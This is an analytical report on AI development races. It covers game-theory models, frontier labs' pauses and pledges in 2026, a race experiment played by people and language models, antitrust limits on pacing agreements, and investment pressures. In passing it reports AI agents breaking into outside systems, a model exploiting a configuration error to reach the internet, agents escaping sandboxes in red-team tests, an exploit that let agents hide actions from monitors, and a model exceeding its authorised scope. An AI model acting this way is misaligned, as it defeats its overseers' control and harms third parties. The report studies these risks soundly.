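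In a race between two developers, each expects to gain 10. With three, each expects to break even, and with four, each expects to lose 5. But if one of the four drops out while the others continue, it expects to lose 20, because it gives up its chance at the prize and still faces the catastrophe. All four would be better off if nobody built AGI, but no developer gains by changing its own choice alone, which economists call an equilibrium.

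In a summary from her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that developers reason they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita adds that the model could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that slowed everyone would relieve the pressure on their own companies, so these executives could sincerely want regulation for self-interested reasons.

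In this model, giving every developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on the number of developers. Below the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers spend some of them on safety. Above it, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. One explanation is that when developers expect to gain from AGI, bringing it closer makes the future more valuable and gives each of them more to lose by rushing. When they expect to lose, faster rivals make waiting even less attractive. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with two or three developers and reduce it in one with ten, though nobody has measured the critical number.

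### Whether a big enough disaster stops the race

One might expect developers to stop racing if the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. Two players, which could be companies or countries, are each able to release AGI. Let V be its value, I the cost of releasing it, π the probability that it is safe, and D the cost of a disaster to each player. The player that releases second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs for the leader and the follower are

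leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D. But leading has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In this range, players release AGI even though they expect to lose by it, and the range widens as D increases.

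For example, suppose that release costs $100 billion, AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe, and the follower gets nothing. Each player would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than $125 billion. But if a disaster would cost each player $10 trillion, release is worthwhile only if AGI is worth more than about $2.6 trillion. If AGI is worth $1 trillion, the leader expects to lose $1.3 trillion and the follower $2 trillion, so both try to lead.

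Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account because a country that does not strike can expect to survive. The destruction a nuclear war would cause is therefore a reason only against striking first, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

A larger potential disaster can even speed up the race if each developer thinks it is more careful than its rival, though at least one of them must be wrong. Each then sees the advantage of leading grow by the cost of the disaster, D, times the difference it believes exists between the two safety probabilities. If a developer believes its AGI is 5 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, a potential $10 trillion disaster adds $500 billion to the expected benefit it sees in going first.

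The cancellation depends on an assumption about the rival, however. Tan compares leading with following a rival that releases AGI at once, and leaves out the possibility that both wait. Suppose instead that if one player waits, the other releases AGI with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. With S at zero, a player then goes first only if

V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π.

If q is 1, this is Tan's result. If q is 0.9, the threshold in the example rises from $125 billion to $375 billion, and for a disaster ten times as costly it rises to about $2.6 trillion. Even a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back makes the threshold depend on the size of the disaster again.

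Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so each player should expect its rival to accelerate. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race starts. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first.

### When selfish developers hold back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that restraint can also survive after a race has started. In its model, two developers choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each can see the other's progress. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced developer stays at or below the threshold. Whenever that developer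 is above it, both developers face a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A catastrophe permanently ends both developers' profits.

Until then, a developer's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. The developers can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing together at the speed of the threshold. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on how the hazard rate compares with two cutoffs. (If the hazard rises as developers pull further ahead of safety, the comparison uses the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

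If α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and g = 0.5, with time in years, each developer's profit grows faster when they race together than when they pace together, by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.1 a year. If the hazard rate is below 0.1, the extra growth is worth the danger to them, and only racing is an equilibrium. Yet even at a hazard rate of 0.05 a year, 20 years of racing would bring a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.

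At hazard rates between 0.1 and 0.3, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth a developer gives up by slowing down while its rival races on. Both developers would prefer to pace in this range, but they can get stuck in a race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a developer with a small lead faces a rival that never slows down. The developer's payoff is 0.3448 if it races from the start and 0.3396 if it slows down, so it races. It would pace if it expected its rival to pace once the two were level.

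Above 0.3, pacing is an equilibrium but constant racing is not. Even against a rival that always races, a leader does better by slowing down for a while. The danger depends on the most advanced system, so the leader's pause provides a period of safety.

This result seems to contradict Tan's because the two models vary different aspects of danger. Fudenberg and Koh vary the probability of a catastrophe that always costs a developer its future profits, while Tan varies the size of the loss from a catastrophe that a player cannot prevent by waiting.

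Pacing also has to start early enough. If safety is too far behind, the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model keeps racing, because waiting for the threshold to catch up would mean a long period of danger with no growth. The model assumes both developers know where the threshold is, but real developers don't. A developer that wants to continue can always claim its systems are still below the threshold.

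### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Pacing in the middle range can depend on each developer's threat to race forever if it catches the other speeding up. The threat is weaker if a developer can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, which is when rivals first see it. With a delay of six months and a threshold that moves at half of full speed, a cheater can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts racing.

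In the example above, with future profits discounted at 25 percent a year and a constant hazard rate of 0.11, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is shorter than about four months. At a hazard rate of 0.15, the limit is about 20 months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium no matter how long the delay is. A developer could therefore benefit from letting outside evaluators see its unreleased models, because its rivals would have less reason to race.

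Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Each team chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only make it cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can respond to what they see, which makes a threat possible. Frontier developers adjust to each other over months and years, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. But there may be no time to respond in the last weeks before a decisive release, and Armstrong and colleagues' model would then be the better guide.

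### What one more month is worth

Unlike these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much faster AI would advance in a race. Its model begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. During this "takeoff period", each developer reserves 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, chooses a fixed share for research that makes its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

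The hazard rate is

λ = (h + kv) × e^(−K).

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, k is the danger of each further step up in capability, v is the speed of those steps, and K is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by about 64%. Slowing down gives developers more time to learn before they reach each level, but it also exposes them to the danger at that level for longer. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay.

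If people learned nothing about safety during a delay, this value would be negative in Gan's calibration, and neither the developers nor a regulator acting for them would want to slow down.

A developer also gains from arriving a month earlier. It gets its profits sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent at Gan's discount rate, and it improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan assumes that a one-year head start over two level rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. With three developers and a prize equal to half of the industry's final value, the better odds from a month's lead are worth another 2.5 percent. The developer gains 2.75 percent in total but counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percent.

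A limit on speed that binds every developer changes this calculation. If everyone slows down together, no developer's odds of winning change, and the industry weighs the full hazard. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by just 0.25 percent.

In Gan's baseline, three racing developers finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the shared rule that maximizes their joint profits, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 5.8 percent, or to 4.1 percent if every developer also puts 25 percent of its computing power into safety. The rule cuts capability research from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent. A rule that could delay arrival by at most a year would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

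The inputs describe a scenario and are not measurements of real companies. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also uses the group's judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the chance to about 40 percent, which he treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. He assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research and then makes the prize contest strong enough to produce that choice, so the model can't be evidence that real developers race this hard.

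### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Racing differs from the common rule because developers compete for the prize and because each developer's speed harms others. Removing the competition alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes about 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Competition therefore appears to account for nearly all of the added risk.

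But if each developer first has to count all of the hazard that its own research adds, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent even with the contest still in place. Removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the gain from better odds of winning. Each force does much less damage without the other, so removing either one first closes much of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

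These shares also depend on the chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap when done first and 20 percent when done second, for an average of 44 percent. In that case, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 percent.

Outside certain ranges, no strength of contest can make developers choose the 50 percent research share that Gan assumes. The fit fails in four cases:

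- The full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent.
- The 12-month pause leaves that chance above about 49 percent.
- More than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having capable models in use, as opposed to building better ones.

Developers still race in the short-takeoff case. When Gan keeps the contest at its baseline strength and shortens the period to 12 months, they put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. If the chance of catastrophe is below 11.8 percent, impatience and the external cost alone push that share past 50 percent. Gan acknowledges that the median probabilities in surveys of AI researchers are below this threshold, at 5 to 10 percent, but argues that his figure should be higher because it applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens. That is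 reasonable, but someone who accepts the survey figures even in that case should not conclude from his model that the prize is the main problem.

| Model | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams choose safety once; the highest score wins; a disaster hurts everyone | Close rivals and strong enmity reduce safety |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Developers split scarce resources between speed and safety | More developers raise the danger; above a critical number they race at an expected loss |
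| Tan | The winner takes nearly everything; a rival releases AGI if a player waits | A larger disaster does not deter release |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two developers see each other's progress and can change speed at any time | Racing at low hazard, racing or pacing in the middle, pacing at high hazard |
| Gan | Three developers each fix a research share; speed improves the odds of a prize | 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when racing; 69 months and 5.8 percent under a common rule |

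The models differ on deterrence because they differ on what a developer can achieve by slowing down. In Tan's model, slowing down achieves nothing because the rival releases AGI anyway. In Gan's, it removes part of the hazard, but the developer gets only a third of that benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it can remove all of the hazard for a time and can lead a rival to hold back too.

### What would slow the race

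A common rule has the largest effect in Gan's model, but somebody has to enforce it, because developers who had only promised to follow it could each improve their odds by secretly speeding up. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed achieves less. If racing developers had to put 25 percent of their computing power into safety, they would raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent. Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026 to leave the race just as fast because it audits safety but doesn't limit speed.

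One developer's pledge to slow down helps if its rivals slow down in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they should, as long as the pledge is credible. In Gan's baseline, when one developer cuts its research to the common-rule level, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as if the same limit bound all three. Rivals also respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what they keep anyway, but they speed up if it is small.

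Reducing the number of developers also helps. With two developers instead of three, the takeoff period in Gan's model lengthens from 18 to about 28 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53 percent. With four developers, that chance rises to 81 percent. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, developers may race less hard when there are more of them, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Mergers also have drawbacks that neither model fully includes, such as higher prices. A single developer would still ignore harm to people outside the company.

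Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can improve outcomes, even though it adds another competitor. In the earlier example, suppose that a public project with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe wins a quarter of the time, and private developers with a 40 percent chance win the rest of the time. The overall chance of catastrophe falls from 40 to 32.5 percent. The private developers may also become more cautious, according to UChicago Harris. But the project has to be fast enough to win sometimes, and its managers have to stay cautious when they fall behind.

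Sharing the prize weakens the reason to race. A "windfall clause" would commit the winner to giving away part of any enormous profit. Tan finds that a large enough share for the follower eliminates the suicide region. In the $10 trillion example, the follower would need about 49 percent of the prize by his formulas. Tan finds that liability could also eliminate the region, but the penalty would have to be twice the disaster's cost to each player, far more than most companies could pay.

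Surprisingly, developers in Gan's model slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they all publish their capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead by doing research, because its rivals see the results at once. Each developer's work also advances the whole industry, so the benefit of faster progress is shared in the same proportion as the added hazard.

The result holds only if developers publish all their research immediately. If they publish late or keep some of it private, part of the reason to race comes back. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can use the published findings. The only hazard in the model is loss of control, so it doesn't count the harm that criminals or hostile governments could do with published research.

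## What AI companies have done under competition

The models of an AI race give different results on whether a developer achieves anything by slowing down. The companies' own conduct provides some evidence. In 2026 they weakened a safety pledge, paused training, cancelled a release and asked governments to slow everyone down.

Evidence that competition makes companies less careful would include loosening safety rules when rivals get close and shortening tests before a competitive launch. Good evidence of restraint would be a company that stops before an accident forces it to, accepts a real loss, and stays stopped until it has fixed the problem, even while rivals carry on. A pause after an accident is weaker evidence, because a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has self-interested reasons to stop. Public appeals for a slowdown are weaker still, because a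 company may hope that a common rule will hamper its competitors.

### Pledges and testing

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In April 2025 OpenAI had similarly written that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

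These are the clearest signs of erosion, because both companies made their caution depend on what competitors do. One safety argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one is more likely to build the most dangerous systems. But any developer can make this argument, including a careless one.

Most of the evidence on testing comes from unnamed insiders at one company, OpenAI. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automated tests can be faster and just as thorough, but only for dangers that someone has thought to test for. One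 person who tested the earlier GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Some employees also blame the AI race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He still believes Anthropic is trying its best.

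### When companies stopped

OpenAI paused training twice in two months. In August it halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the halt to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Smaller training runs continued, as did Astra work that met the new security standards. According to OpenAI, the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

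The slowdown was expensive for OpenAI, whose new monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was shifting resources towards safety. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said that it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to TheWrap. But OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the slowdown.

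OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Accounts of the trigger differ. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents' probing of government websites, which OpenAI disclosed on 25 September. The timing favours the first account, because training resumed on 1 October and an 11-day pause must therefore have begun around 20 September, before that disclosure.

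OpenAI said it would not resume training until it was confident in its new safeguards, and expected to need more pauses as the technology advanced, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes. They found ways to escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting. The pause looks like restraint, although OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. In October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

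OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is probably the best evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the model reached the public. But customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI soon had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

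There is no public sign that any rival stopped because OpenAI had. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills. It left the rest of its training running. Its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, so it could easily have paused even if OpenAI had not. Meta apparently did not slow down in August, judging by the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

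OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, compared with a delay of 51 months under the common rule in Gan's model. OpenAI paused for the more limited purpose of repairing its security, and a developer can race as hard as before once its repairs are done.

### A race between people

It is easier to see how rivals respond to each other in a laboratory. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as companies in a race. Their analysis covers 338 players. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more at once:

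| Player's choice | Points if the rival plays Safe | Points if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. The winner, or each tied player, then risked a setback that wiped out everything that player had earned. The probability of a setback was

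q = p × (Unsafe rounds / all rounds),

where p, the maximum risk, was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The data did not support either of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They had expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a player's general taste for risk to predict the player's choices.

The game's payoffs may partly explain the first result. If the rival plays Safe in all nine rounds, a player who does the same gets 59 points, 9 from the rounds and 50 from half of the prize. A player who instead plays Unsafe once wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the player expects about 99 points. The high maximum risk therefore does little to deter a player who needs only a small lead.

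The strongest pattern, which came from an unplanned analysis, was that people tended to copy their rivals. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players who expected to lose also had little reason to be careful, because a setback could hurt them only if they caught up.

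The players' copying supports Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that developers adjust to each other's moves, although Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their analysis does not establish cause. The copying also suggests that visible restraint could spread. But the players saw each other's progress, past choices and accumulated risk after every round, while AI companies see little of each other's safety work. A setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, so the game can't show how people behave when one competitor's haste endangers everybody, which is the main danger in the race models. Companies also answer to boards, investors and regulators, which the players did not have.

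### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

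Models with similar averages could play quite differently. The best predictor of the next move was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the distance between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models. People also varied much more among themselves. Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven common patterns of play, and people's games appeared in every pattern, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

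These numbers are poor measures of how cautious a model is. Pham and colleagues tested whether another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. The wording of the prompt also affected how models played. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When the prompt described its company's executive as a strong risk-taker, those rates rose to 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead. The results are therefore little evidence of how a company would behave, even one that took its advice from a language model.

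### Asking for a common rule

If AI developers rush because their competitors do, a developer that wants to slow down has good reason to ask all of them to slow down. Employees of AI companies asked for this in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A July 2026 statement, apparently the same letter, refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

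On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slowing AI development rather than halting it. He proposed that independent evaluators first get employee-like access to each company's systems and training, that companies then coordinate their pace, and that countries eventually cooperate as well. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he argued that AI was speeding up the creation of its successors faster than safety research could follow, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown existing safeguards to be inadequate.

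Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each backed a variation of the plan.

Companies' actions on binding rules are more revealing than their endorsements, which are easy to make. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post critical of the big developers, says that OpenAI dropped its opposition to California safety bills in September. In November, OpenAI also acted on the first of Amodei's steps by announcing that researchers from METR and Apollo Research would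 independently evaluate its models' safety.

Governments were less receptive. Days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said America could not pause because China would not. President Trump later called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* objected that the companies had written the rules before announcing who could join, and the essay did say Amodei wanted to widen America's lead over China.

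In November, just before Anthropic's expected stock-market listing, Altman said he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing. He called this a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to TheWrap.

### Whether competitors may agree on a pace

Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits. The Sherman Act of 1890, America's main competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A company that slows down alone does not run this risk, and neither do companies that obey a law slowing all of them.

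Safety is a difficult defence for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Court ruled that a defendant cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Defending a pact to slow AI on the grounds that racing is dangerous comes close to making that claim. A later statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harms. Holland & Knight think it gives pacing agreements only partial protection.

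Leading AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any lab with a concern. He also mentioned a 2014 policy under which companies can share technical information about cyberattacks. That policy is a useful precedent for companies warning each other about escaped agents, but it doesn't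 settle whether they can agree on when to release a model.

Four subscribers to AI services sued within days of the essay. They claim that the companies coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paying customers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They accept that AI should slow down for safety but object to the companies arranging the slowdown privately. To win, they will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that they expressed similar views. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special legal protection.

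Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The economic worry is that, by agreeing on a pace, companies can keep their lead while spending less on research. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint profits but also makes customers wait years longer for better systems, and he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. An agreement on pace can also hold back safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it.

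Different rules burden different companies. Limits on how fast the most advanced AI can be developed mainly restrain the leading companies, while expensive audits are hardest on small ones.

### The White House Accord

The companies have so far agreed only to monitoring and audits. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

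AI Central argues that every signatory already does these things and had publicly asked for more. If Congress later makes the measures compulsory, smaller developers would have to set them up from scratch. The concern about cost is fair, but a small developer with a dangerous model may need an auditor as much as a large one does.

In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, and developers would use some of any extra safety from the audits to go faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept spending 50 percent of their computing power on research to advance AI, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But developers would raise that share to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Making the accord law would not change this, because each developer would still choose its own speed.

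Gan does not model how well the audits would work. An auditor who finds that agents can hide from their monitors, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI, might persuade a company to stop and fix the problem. His model leaves out this kind of slowdown.

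## How investment affects the pace of development

Investors influence the speed each developer chooses, because OpenAI and Anthropic need far more money than they have earned so far from selling AI.

The argument that investment speeds up AI starts with developers committing money before they know what customers will pay. Customers' software budgets are too small to repay that money, so developers need revenue on the scale of what employers spend on wages. Managers who slow down lose their funding to managers who don't, so even a manager who thinks the technology is dangerous has to keep going.

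### The money already promised

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent on 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of it goes on data centres and chips.

Anthropic mostly rents its computing power. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that in November the company disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year ending September 2027. That is slightly more than its current sales, which were $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that about half of the total is due through 2030. That leaves roughly $117 billion a year to pay between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Anthropic may also pay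 $150 billion to $175 billion more under deals that don't set a fixed amount.

Developers have a sensible reason to promise so much so early, even though they are gambling on future demand, because they may otherwise have to pay extra for computing power later. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed this mainly on $2 billion of charges for matching donations and $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than the same power under a multi-year contract.

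OpenAI's revenue is less certain. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of September, and the *Wall Street Journal* found it roughly flat through November, about 20 percent below the company's target, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in late September, citing unnamed sources, but Friar's figure seems more reliable. Annualised revenue here includes an estimate of what customers would spend in a year if they kept using OpenAI's products at their recent rate, according to Realtid's *OpenAI:s nya siffror gör marknaden nervös*. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, though the company may have changed its plans since.

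### What $725 billion has to earn

Suppose the four big companies want their 2026 spending back over five years, with a 10 percent annual return. The yearly payment A on a sum K, at a return r over n years, is

A = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

With K at $725 billion, the payment is about $191 billion a year over five years. Five years is a reasonable guess for chips, which go out of date quickly, but buildings and power lines last longer. Over ten years, the payment falls to $118 billion a year. Electricity and staff are extra costs. If they take half of revenue, the five-year case requires $382 billion in annual sales.

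The claim about wage bills is right about the investment boom as a whole, though not about any single year of it. The world spends well over $1 trillion a year on software, enough to cover one year of this investment without drawing on wages. But the companies plan to keep investing. If they spent $725 billion every year, by the fifth year they would need $956 billion a year to recover it, which would require about $1.9 trillion in sales if running costs took half. Software budgets could hardly cover that. American employers alone pay more than $10 trillion a year in wages, which is why investors care so much about whether AI can do people's jobs.

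Companies can recoup some of this investment without new AI customers, because Alphabet and Meta also use their data centres for search and advertising. Adding up the revenue of every company in the industry would count some money twice, since much of what Anthropic's customers pay goes on to Google and Amazon for computing power.

### Money spent, money owed and money still to raise

Investment in a data centre leads a developer to do more training runs, because once the chips are in place, each extra run costs little beyond electricity and staff time. The money already spent is a sunk cost. Hurrying cannot recover it, so a rational manager ignores it when deciding whether to delay a model.

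A payment due next year should not affect a developer's decision whether to delay a release, as long as the developer can afford the payment. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent between the second and third quarters. If a three-month delay prevented another such rise, the company would lose about $8 billion in sales, whether it owed its suppliers $70 billion or nothing. The debt matters only if losing the $8 billion would leave the company unable to pay. In that case, shareholders may prefer a reckless release, since they keep the profit if it works and creditors bear much of the loss if it doesn't.

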